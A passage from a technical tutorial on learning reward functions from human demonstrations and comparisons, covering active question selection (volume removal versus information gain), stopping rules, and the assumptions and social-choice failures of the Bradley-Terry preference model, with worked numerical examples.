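The choice depends mainly on the quality of the demonstrations and on whether people can keep answering questions during training.

| Available data | Suitable approach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled demonstrations of a task that random play rarely solves, and people who can answer questions throughout | Imitate first, then learn a reward from comparisons | Weak demonstrations keep holding the policy back |
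| Human-written responses and comparisons for a language model | Fine-tune first, then train a reward model; or train both jointly | After separate stages, the reward model lacks what only the demonstrations show |
| Imperfect demonstrations of clearly different quality, and nobody to answer questions later | Rank them and use T-REX | The reward may fail in states that no demonstration reached |
| Unranked, imperfect demonstrations and no comparisons | D-REX | More noise may not mean worse behaviour |
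| A small number of both, perhaps with rankings or examples of failure | Train on both at once, as LEOPARD does | The agent may surpass demonstrations that still rank above it |

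## Choosing which questions to ask and when to stop

After one demonstration of route C, the coffee robot's probabilities for "speed", "balanced" and "caution" are 0.303, 0.394 and 0.303. Suppose its owner has time to answer a few questions, each comparing two of the four routes. The robot would learn much more from some pairs than from others. Active querying means choosing each question based on the robot's current belief.

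Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced the first version of DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. It forms a starting belief from the demonstrations, then repeatedly searches for the most useful pair of trajectories to show the person. Bıyık and colleagues later changed how the method measures usefulness. Both versions are greedy, meaning they consider only the effect of the next answer. Planning the whole sequence of questions, with later ones depending on earlier answers, would be better, but finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows.

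### Volume removal

An answer $q$ to a question $Q$ multiplies the belief in each set of weights, $b(w)$, by the probability that those weights give to the answer. Before rescaling, the total belief falls from 1 to

$$\bar P(q) = \sum_w b(w)\, P(q \mid Q, w)$$

which is also the probability with which the robot expected that answer. The amount lost, $1 - \bar P(q)$, is the volume that the answer removes. Palan and colleagues chose the question with the largest expected volume removal:

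$$V(Q) = \sum_q \bar P(q)\left(1 - \bar P(q)\right) = 1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2$$

With two options, $V$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely. If the robot shows route A twice, for example, the owner can only pick at random, so $V$ is 0.5 even though the answer reveals nothing about the weights.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that identical options always maximize volume removal. Their printed proof mistakenly squares the answer probabilities under each set of weights before averaging them, whereas the formula above averages first. Squaring first would give a score of zero to a question that perfectly separated two halves of the candidates, although they call such a question optimal in their own example. The theorem is still true, because with $K$ options $\sum_q \bar P(q)^2$ cannot be less than $1/K$, and identical options reach that value.

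Volume removal has nevertheless worked in many experiments. Bıyık explains that it works because the search usually stops at a local optimum, where the two trajectories in the pair differ.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. If $H$ is the entropy in bits, it can be written as

$$I(Q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(q \mid w)\right]$$

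The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights, so it measures how hard the question is for the person. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

The table applies both measures to the coffee robot's belief, with β = 1 for comparisons.

| Pair | Probability of choosing the first route under "speed", "balanced", "caution" | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's average uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
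|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.29 | 0.500 |
| C and B | 0.77, 0.55, 0.31 | 0.995 | 0.898 | 0.10 | 0.496 |
| A and D | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.873 | 0.794 | 0.08 | 0.415 |
| C and D | 0.77, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0 | 0.356 |
| A and A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

Comparing A with B gives about three times as much information as comparing C with B, but volume removal scores the two questions almost equally. Comparing C with D gives no information, because all three candidates predict the same answer, yet volume removal gives this identical pair the same score as the best question.

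When the weights are continuous, the software estimates the averages from $M$ samples drawn from the belief. This takes the same order of computation as volume removal.

Information gain depends on the assumed β, since β determines how well the person can answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question divides the plausible speeds in half, but no passenger could tell the options apart. A robot that assumes too high a β can still ask questions that the person can't answer reliably. With the same belief but β = 10 for comparisons, the coffee robot would expect 0.72 bits from comparing C with B and 0.61 from comparing A with B, so it would ask about C and B. If the owner's β is really 1, that question gains only 0.10 bits.

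### Are the questions easier to answer?

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car on a highway, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and the Fetch robot arm. To save time, they chose each question from 500,000 random pairs with precomputed features. In 100 runs per task with random true rewards, learning was faster with information gain on every task. Its questions also led to fewer wrong answers from the simulated users, especially early on. Adding an "about equal" answer improved volume removal, partly because pairs of identical options no longer maximized it, but learning was still faster with information gain.

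The researchers then tested the questions on 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a physical Fetch arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On the driving and tossing tasks, they were also significantly less likely with these questions to say they could not tell the options apart.

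At the end of those two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimized for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This is weaker evidence than the ratings because, as the paper describes it, participants rated their agreement with the statement that trajectory A suited them better than trajectory B, and A always came from information gain. People who tend to agree with statements would have favoured A.

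Easy questions can have a drawback too. Bıyık and colleagues cite later work suggesting that these questions may mislead people into thinking the robot has not learned something it already has. For example, a person who has just said that the cup should stay away from the laptop may be puzzled to see another route that passes close to the laptop.

### Should demonstrations come first?

Bıyık and colleagues also state a theorem that collecting demonstrations before choosing questions by information gain yields at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. They reason that a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can target its questions better if it has already seen the demonstration.

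The argument is sound for a single question, because a robot that has seen the demonstration could still ask the question it would have asked without it, so choosing the best question cannot leave the robot worse off. The same holds for a longer sequence if the robot plans all the questions optimally. But the proof assumes that greedy questions chosen after the demonstration give at least as much information in total as greedy questions chosen before it. Greedy choice only guarantees the best next question, which can leave poor options for later.

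A small example shows that the theorem can fail. Suppose a robot has to learn whether its owner likes or dislikes crossing the rug, and whether the owner likes or dislikes passing the window. All four combinations are equally likely, and the owner's answers to comparisons almost always match these preferences. If the robot asks questions first, it gains one bit by asking about the rug and another by asking about the window. It then knows both preferences, so a demonstration cannot add any information.

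Now suppose the demonstration comes first and shows each preference correctly with probability two thirds, as the Boltzmann model allows. If the owner demonstrates a route that includes both the rug and the window, the probability that they like both is 4/9, that they like only the rug 2/9, only the window 2/9, and neither 1/9. Asking about the rug alone would gain 0.92 bits. Asking whether the owner would accept a short delay to have both, which only someone who likes both would do, would gain 0.99 bits, so a greedy robot asks that instead.

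If the answer is no, three combinations remain, and one more question cannot always separate them. The robot ends up uncertain a third of the time. On average, the demonstration and two answers provide 1.69 bits, compared with 2 bits when the questions come first. The result is the same for each of the four possible demonstrations.

According to the paper itself, greedy information gain has no general guarantee because it lacks adaptive submodularity, the property that a question can never become more useful after the robot has received other answers.

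In simulations on the same four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues gave the robot one demonstration either before or after 15 questions. They used only one because more would have made the difference between the orders very small. Over 100 runs per task, the learned weights were consistently closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small. Both orders did much better than using no demonstration, particularly after only a few questions.

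### When to stop asking

Each question takes the person's time, so at some point another answer is not worth the time it takes. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost $c(Q)$, in the same units as the information $I(Q)$, and choose the question that maximizes $I(Q) - c(Q)$. They stop when that maximum is negative, and they state that this stopping rule is optimal.

Half of the claim is correct. The rule never stops too late by its own measure, because if some question's gain exceeds its cost, asking it and then stopping is at least as good as stopping now. To show that the rule never stops too early, the proof uses the fact that answers to future questions partly overlap, so together they cannot give more information than the sum of what each would give on its own now. If every question costs more than its current gain, the whole set must also cost more than its total gain.

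This argument works if the robot fixes all the questions in advance. It fails if a later question can depend on an earlier answer. Suppose a household robot lays the table and folds towels, and its owner cares about only one of these tasks. For that task, the owner prefers one of two methods, so there are four equally likely cases. The robot has three possible questions:

- Comparing the two ways of laying the table gains 0.5 bits, because half the time the owner doesn't care and answers at random.
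- Comparing the two ways of folding towels gains 0.5 bits for the same reason.
- Asking which task matters also gains 0.5 bits, if the owner answers correctly 89% of the time.

If each question must provide at least 0.6 bits to be worth asking, a robot following the rule stops at once. But suppose the robot asks which task matters and then asks about the task the owner names. The second question now provides 0.89 bits. Together, the two questions provide 1.39 bits, more than the 1.2 required, so they were worth asking. A robot can avoid this error by checking pairs of questions before it stops, but this takes more computation.

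Such cases may be uncommon, because gains usually shrink as the belief narrows. In simulations on four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The cost favoured pairs that differed mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret. However, the researchers set the cost's constant term by finding when the learned weights stopped getting closer to the true weights of 100 simulated users. A real user's true weights are unknown, so the team on a real project would have to decide how many minutes one bit of information is worth.

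### What one demonstration saves

The first DemPref experiments used volume removal on three simulated tasks. Palan and colleagues measured alignment, the average cosine similarity between the weights in the robot's belief and the true weights. Alignment equals 1 if every set of weights in the belief points in the right direction. They counted how many questions the robot needed without a demonstration to reach the alignment it achieved with one demonstration and ten questions.

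| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. These figures are rough because each condition had only eight runs. The paper also describes sessions of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or extrapolation.

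More demonstrations did not always help. With three instead of one, the robot learned faster in Lunar Lander and, at first, in driving. On the Fetch arm it learned more slowly than with one, though still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, which are harder to produce for the arm. A planning program generated the demonstrations from the true weights, so human error in controlling the arm was not the cause. Another possible cause is that DemPref's starting belief, as printed, omits a normaliser, and the resulting error grows with every demonstration.

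A demonstration can also help to generate questions. In a variant called iterated correction, the person ranks two new trajectories together with the original demonstration, and the winner goes into the next question, so at least one option is always reasonable. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In Lunar Lander, ten questions with iterated correction matched about 20 without it when the demonstration was the worst of 100, and about 15 when it was the best. The robot also learned more from each question when it asked for a ranking instead of only the favourite. It learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five.

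### The study on a real robot arm

Palan and colleagues also ran the study in which 15 people steered a robot arm by keyboard. They compared DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions, to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations. They chose these amounts so that a simulated user would teach the robot about equally well with either method. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and tested it with the objects in new positions.

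Participants judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.0201 for both), though they did not find it significantly easier. After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't reach for the target. It had learned to weight obstacle avoidance too heavily, and in one test the obstacle was closer than in training, so staying away scored higher than completing the task.

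The study shows that one demonstration combined with questions can beat several demonstrations when people find demonstrations hard to give. It does not show how much the demonstration contributed, because no group answered questions without also giving a demonstration. The study also chose its questions by volume removal, and the later method might have produced clearer ones. Waiting for new questions took roughly 11 minutes per person.

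### Choosing the type of feedback

A robot can also use information gain to decide whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Jeon and colleagues propose requesting the type of feedback with the largest expected gain. They tested a simpler version on eight grids of 25 × 25 coloured squares, four for training and four for testing. The reward had three weights, one for each component of a square's colour. The simulated people never made mistakes, so each answer ruled out every reward that disagreed with it. The robot asked for whatever feedback would leave the smallest set of possible rewards. Showing identical options would rule out nothing, so this version of volume removal avoids the earlier problem.

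The experiment covered 50 true rewards, with ten requests for each. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons became better once the robot had a rough idea of the reward. This matches the order that DemPref fixes in advance. Using both gave a more accurate reward than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

However, the test favoured demonstrations in three ways. The simulated demonstrators were perfect, and a demonstration counted as one request, as a comparison did, however long it would take a person. The robot also judged demonstrations by the average size of the set that would remain but comparisons by the worst case, which can only make comparisons look less useful. Jeon and colleagues note that the effort each request takes could be subtracted from its gain, but they did not test this. The order can change when people are noisier,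 as it did for the coffee robot at β = 1.

### Language models

With a neural reward model, developers can use an ensemble of networks in place of samples from the belief and calculate the information gain from the networks' predictions. The gain is high when each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions disagree. This estimate can be unreliable because networks trained on the same comparisons can share the same error. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions by the networks' disagreement can make learning worse.

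A theoretical result from 2025 suggests that language models may need less deliberate exploration than robots. Wu, Yang and colleagues showed that a policy trained with a KL penalty can gather comparisons as it learns by acting on its current reward estimates, with no bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied enough to be informative. The result does not rule out that well-chosen questions could reduce the number of comparisons needed, which may matter most when each comparison takes an expert's time.

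### Dividing a fixed budget of time

Information gained per minute is a better guide to choosing questions than the number of questions asked, because a demonstration might take as long as several answers.

1. Time a few practice demonstrations and answers, including any wait for the software. Use assigned rewards to estimate β for each type of feedback, since β affects which question looks best.
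2. Set aside time for some randomly chosen comparisons, and keep these out of training. Actively chosen pairs are a poor test set because the method picks pairs it finds hard to predict.
3. Start with one demonstration if the person can control the system reasonably well and the reward has many unknown weights.
4. Before each further request, estimate the information gain of the best comparison and of another demonstration. Divide each by the minutes it would take and request the larger.
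5. Stop when neither the next answer nor the next two together are likely to improve the robot's behaviour enough to justify the time.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner has ten minutes, a demonstration takes two minutes and a comparison takes 30 seconds. After the demonstration of C, another demonstration would gain about 0.20 bits, or 0.10 per minute. Comparing A with B would gain 0.29 bits, or 0.57 per minute, so the robot should ask for that comparison. Comparisons would have been the better choice from the start in this example because there are only three candidates to tell apart. A demonstration is more useful when it provides evidence about many weights at once.

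The last step measures a question's value in expected return instead of bits, because some information about the weights never changes the robot's choice. The robot would now take C, with an expected return of 1.20. If the owner compared A with B, the robot would take whichever route the owner preferred, raising the expected return by 0.26 to 1.46. Comparing C with B would raise it only to 1.28. If the owner's time is worth more than 0.26 units of return per question, and the option of a second question would not make asking worthwhile, the robot should stop and take C.

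## Checking the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model

The coffee robot chose its questions assuming that its owner's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula gives each item one score, and only the gap between two scores affects the choice. It treats answers as independent, assumes the same amount of noise for every pair and every person, and uses the logistic curve to turn gaps into probabilities. Real answers violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Some violations only distort the estimated gaps, but others cause the wrong item to be ranked first.

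### A test of fit

In the earlier example of three written answers, people preferred A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons and B to C in 20 of 30. Those results can't test the model, because two score gaps can match any two proportions. Comparing A with C can test the model, because the same two gaps must then match three proportions. For example, people might prefer A to C in only 24 of 40 comparisons, or 60%, when the model predicted 86%.

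Maximum likelihood estimation gives the scores at which each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins, which are 54 for A, 30 for B and 26 for C. The fitted scores are 0.82 for A, 0.17 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted | Observed wins for the first answer | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 66% | 30 | 26.3 |
| B over C | 67% | 54% | 20 | 16.3 |
| A over C | 60% | 69% | 24 | 27.7 |

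The likelihood-ratio statistic measures the total misfit:

$$G^2 = 2 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \ln \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}\, p_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $n_{ij}\,p_{ij}$ is the number expected under the fitted model. The sum includes both wins and losses and equals 5.1. If the model is right and the sample is large, $G^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus the number of free gaps, which leaves one here. A misfit at least this large would then occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.024).

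The p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the misfit. With ten times as many comparisons and the same proportions, $G^2$ would be 51. In a very large data set even a trivial misfit is statistically significant, so the gap between the observed 60% and the fitted 69% is more useful than the p-value. The test also doesn't show which assumption failed.

This test is rarely possible with language-model data, because most pairs of responses are judged only once. Engineers can instead check calibration on held-out comparisons. When the model gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose it about 80% of the time. Engineers can also train a second network that reads both responses together and predicts the choice directly. If it predicts new comparisons clearly better, scoring each response separately may be losing information, although the second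 network may simply have learned more about the text.

### Transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity means that if most choices favour A over B and most favour B over C, then most also favour A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same conditions, that A is chosen over C at least as often as A is chosen over B and at least as often as B is chosen over C. The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong version. So does any model in which the probability of choosing one item over another rises with the difference in their scores, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

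The three answers pass the weak test, but they fail the strong one because 60% is less than 75%. Replacing the logistic curve with another rising curve would therefore not reproduce these proportions. Assuming that some raters are more careless than others would not help either, if all raters agree on the order of the answers.

People who are each consistent could still produce these results as a group. Suppose that, of 60 people, 36 rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 9 rank them C, A, B, 4 rank them B, C, A, and 11 rank them C, B, A. Then 75% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. A similar pattern could arise if some pairs are harder to judge than others. If B is a copy of A with one obvious mistake, the better answer is easy to spot, but A and C may differ in a dozen ways, which makes them harder to compare.

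A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each person's ranking is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however much data is collected. With 30 comparisons per pair, $G^2$ would be 10.2 (p = 0.001).

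To detect intransitive individuals, one needs a stricter condition. Any mixture of consistent rankings satisfies

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

The left side is 0.82 for the three answers and exactly 1 for the cycle above. If each preference in the cycle were 75% instead of two thirds, the left side would be 1.25, which could only happen if some people answered inconsistently.

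Amos Tversky reported cyclical choices in 1969, using gambles designed to provoke them. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data and data from more than 20 other studies. They concluded that many of the results were compatible with transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment. Cycles in pooled data are therefore weak evidence that any one person's preferences are cyclical.

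A general preference model can represent cycles because it estimates the probability for each pair directly. But with 100 items there are 4,950 probabilities to estimate instead of 99 score gaps, and comparing 16 responses with one another takes 120 evaluations instead of 16 scores. There is also no reward to maximize. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse one way round this, Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other allowed policy:

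$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_1,\, y_2 \sim \pi_2}\left[P(y_1 \succ y_2)\right]$$

In the cycle above, this policy would produce each answer a third of the time.

### Other available options

Luce's axiom implies that adding an option never changes the odds between two others. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has "balanced" weights and β = 1, and chooses route C 34% of the time. If we add a copy of C that runs a millimetre to the left, the formula gives the two versions a combined share of 51% and cuts route A's share from 28% to 21%. An owner who couldn't tell the two versions apart would presumably split C's original 34% between them.

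People also break the axiom when the new option is clearly different. In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto found that people choosing between two rival products were more likely to pick the first when a third was added that was plainly worse than the first but not plainly worse than the second.

These failures matter most for demonstrations and rankings, where people choose among many options. A robot arm has a vast number of nearly identical motions, and the normaliser sums over all of them. Comparing only two items at a time avoids much of the problem. For demonstrations, one can group near-duplicates and treat each group as a single option. To test the axiom, one can ask people to choose between two options, then add a third and see whether the odds between the first two change.

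### Independence, noise and the shape of the curve

The test of fit assumed 110 independent answers. If people had answered every question twice and repeated their first answer from memory, only 55 would be independent. $G^2$ would fall to 2.6 and the p-value would rise to 0.11. To avoid overstating the evidence, analysts can estimate uncertainty by resampling people, keeping each person's answers together, instead of resampling single answers. They can also randomise the order of questions and spread out any repeats.

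People may also adjust their answers to suit the purpose of the study. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a system. This can bias thousands of answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers doesn't average out the error.

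Raters also differ in how carefully they answer. Suppose half have a β of 2 and half have a β of 0.2, but all share the same scores. When two items differ by 1, the careful raters pick the better one 88% of the time and the careless raters 55%, for an average of 72%. A single Bradley-Terry curve that matches this average predicts 94% for a difference of 3, but the actual average would be 82%. A calibration plot would therefore show a poor fit, even though each rater exactly follows a Bradley-Terry curve with their own β. If each rater has answered enough questions, one can estimate a separate β for each.

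Changing the curve usually matters less. Thurstone's normal curve gives nearly the same predictions as the logistic curve, except for very lopsided pairs. For those pairs, allowing for random mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues did, may have a larger effect than changing the curve.

### When raters want different things

Careless raters weaken the signal, but raters with different values can reverse it. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of value from response X compared with Y, while the other 40% lose 10 units. If each person reports their favourite, X wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then scores X higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, although its average value relative to Y is

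$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$$

If the 40% lost only 0.1 units instead of 10, each person would still give the same answers, but X would have an average value of +0.56. From these answers alone, no algorithm could pick the better response in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always rank items by average value.

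They call anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for those who need the money.

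One can check for this kind of disagreement by asking the same person the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This would happen if every labeler picked the better response with a probability of 84%, and in that case each labeler would also agree with their own earlier answer 73% of the time. It would also happen if 84% of labelers always preferred one response and 16% always preferred the other, but in that case each labeler would repeat their own answer every time.

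### The hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when people disagree, the Bradley-Terry scores rank items by their Borda counts, provided that people compare every pair equally often and each item has its own free score. An item's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another item.

The best fit of the Bradley-Terry model makes each item's expected wins equal to its actual wins. When every pair appears equally often, an item with a higher score has more expected wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

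A response's Borda count depends on which other responses people compare it with. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If people compare only X and Y, X comes first. If they compare all three pairs equally often, Y comes first, because it wins 70% of its comparisons (40% against X and 100% against Z) and X wins 60%. But if nine in ten comparisons are between X and Y, X comes first again. A team can therefore change which response wins by changing which pairs it shows people.

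The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, Y wins only 40% of its comparisons, and X comes first with 60%.

Each person's contribution to an item's Borda count is the item's percentile in that person's ranking. This limits the influence of extreme values, so a disaster for a minority counts the same as an ordinary low ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this limit can also be a safeguard, since a system that gave full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

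### Unanimous preferences that the reward gets wrong

The Bradley-Terry model respects unanimous preferences when each answer's score can vary freely, but it may not when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose 60% of people like both detail and humour, with weights of 2 and 1, and 40% dislike both, with weights of −1 and −1. They compare answers that differ by one unit of either detail or humour, but never both. The answer with more detail or humour wins 60% of the time, so the fitted weight is 0.41 for each feature.

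An answer with one more unit of detail and 1.5 units less humour is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 units more to the 60% group and −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 units more to the 40% group. Everyone prefers this answer, but its fitted reward is about 0.2 lower.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that such failures can occur even when everyone ranks every item. They use two requirements from the theory of voting:

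- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one item to another, the learned ranking must do so too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences across all pairs form a ranking, and some linear reward can produce it, the learned ranking must match it.

For linear rewards, the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses can violate both requirements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the construction behind the proof, which includes two nearly identical items that everyone ranks the same way. Reversing their order barely changes the loss, so the fitted reward ranks them in the wrong order and fits the larger comparisons better.

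Ge and colleagues also show that training on the majority's choice for each pair can meet the majority requirement, but that no linear rule based only on majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their own rule meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the item with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could put next without contradicting a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) breaks cycles by dropping some majority preferences, but never unanimous ones, and then uses linear programming to find a reward for the remaining preferences.

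These guarantees take extra work in practice, because a team needs several people to judge the same pair before it can estimate what the majority prefers. The requirements also concern only the order of the options, so choosing X over Y satisfies both even though X is worth 3.4 less than Y on average.

### How much average value can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure that loss directly. They assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same β for all users. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value its policy delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable value.

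If each user gives only one answer, and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning achieves this limit. Without a KL penalty, the standard method of optimizing a single Bradley-Terry reward has a distortion of at most the square of the same expression.

| β | Chance of preferring a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Limit for any method, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for the standard method |
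|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Greater consistency makes the problem worse, because the rate of random mistakes depends on how strongly people feel. In the example of X and Y, if everyone answered with β = 1, the people who gain 1 unit would pick X only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 would almost never pick it. X would then win 44% of its comparisons, and the model would correctly rank Y higher. Above a β of about 1.6, X would win most of its comparisons and the model would wrongly rank it higher.

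The limit comes from a population in which each response in a pair is equally likely to win. At β = 5, suppose 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The 2.5% pick the special response almost every time, and the rest pick against it slightly more than half the time, so overall it wins half of its comparisons. The other pairs are also even, because every user values those responses equally. The special response has 2.5 times the average value of the others, but nothing in the answers identifies it. If each user answered several questions, a method could look for users who always pick the same response, which is a reason to record who gave each answer.

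The standard method can do far worse when there is a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Suppose β = 10 and nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one user in 4,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost all the comparisons are against C. B beats C about 3.0 times in 10,000 and A beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting policy almost never produces C and is equally likely to produce A or B, training moves it towards B, although A's average value is 400 times B's.

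These are worst cases, and this one occurs only when the training comparisons are very unlike what the policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the standard method can be when the two match. They also note that public leaderboards fit the same model to votes from very different users and show new and highly ranked systems more often, so a leaderboard's top system may not be the most useful on average.

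### Models with more than one score

One alternative gives each group of raters its own scores. If a share $\alpha_g$ of people belongs to group $g$, the probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_g \alpha_g\, \sigma(s_i^g - s_j^g)$$

Fitting this model requires several answers from each person or some information about who they are. If each person gives only one anonymous answer, a 60% win rate could come from two groups with opposed preferences or from a single group that finds the two options hard to compare. Dividing people into groups also leaves less data for each group, and someone still has to decide whose reward the policy should optimize.

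Siththaranjan and colleagues instead learn a distribution of scores for each response. One version gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, as in Thurstone's general law with no correlation between the two items. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. They tested both on a public data set in which raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The models' input did not include which criterion the rater had used. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful responses.

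| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

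The cautious versions judge each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. Compared with the single-score model, this nearly halved the rate of harmful preferences for the model with a fixed set of scores, but lowered it by only about a fifth for the mean-and-spread model. Both cautious versions lost about two percentage points in helpfulness. Without the cautious rule, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the single-score model, so the benefit comes from using the spread to avoid disputed responses.

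The spread can also reveal that a data set mixes different standards. The mean-and-spread model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. The other version attributed 63%, 53% and 41%, respectively. Because the two versions disagree so much, the drop on the mixture is more informative than any single percentage. Both versions also draw the two scores independently, although the same rater judges both responses by the same standard.

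*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* similarly assigns a probability to each point on a rating scale, so the distribution can have two peaks for a response that people either love or hate. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. However, accuracy at picking the preferred response does not show whether the peaks match real groups of people.

Ratings supply some of the missing information about the strength of preferences. If people could report their values accurately, ordinary regression on those values would recover the average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, and Y would beat X. But one person may rate as "good" what another rates as "neutral". Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train a reward function to put trajectories in the order of their ratings, without fixing how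 far apart the rating categories are. In their study of two robot tasks, participants reported a low mental workload, and the method did better than an earlier rating-based one despite substantial differences between participants. However, their theoretical guarantees assume a single reward function and ratings without errors.

### Summed reward or regret

The formula must also compare the right quantity. Most work assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the robot heading for the goal.

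Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best available course. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip $\xi$ is

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

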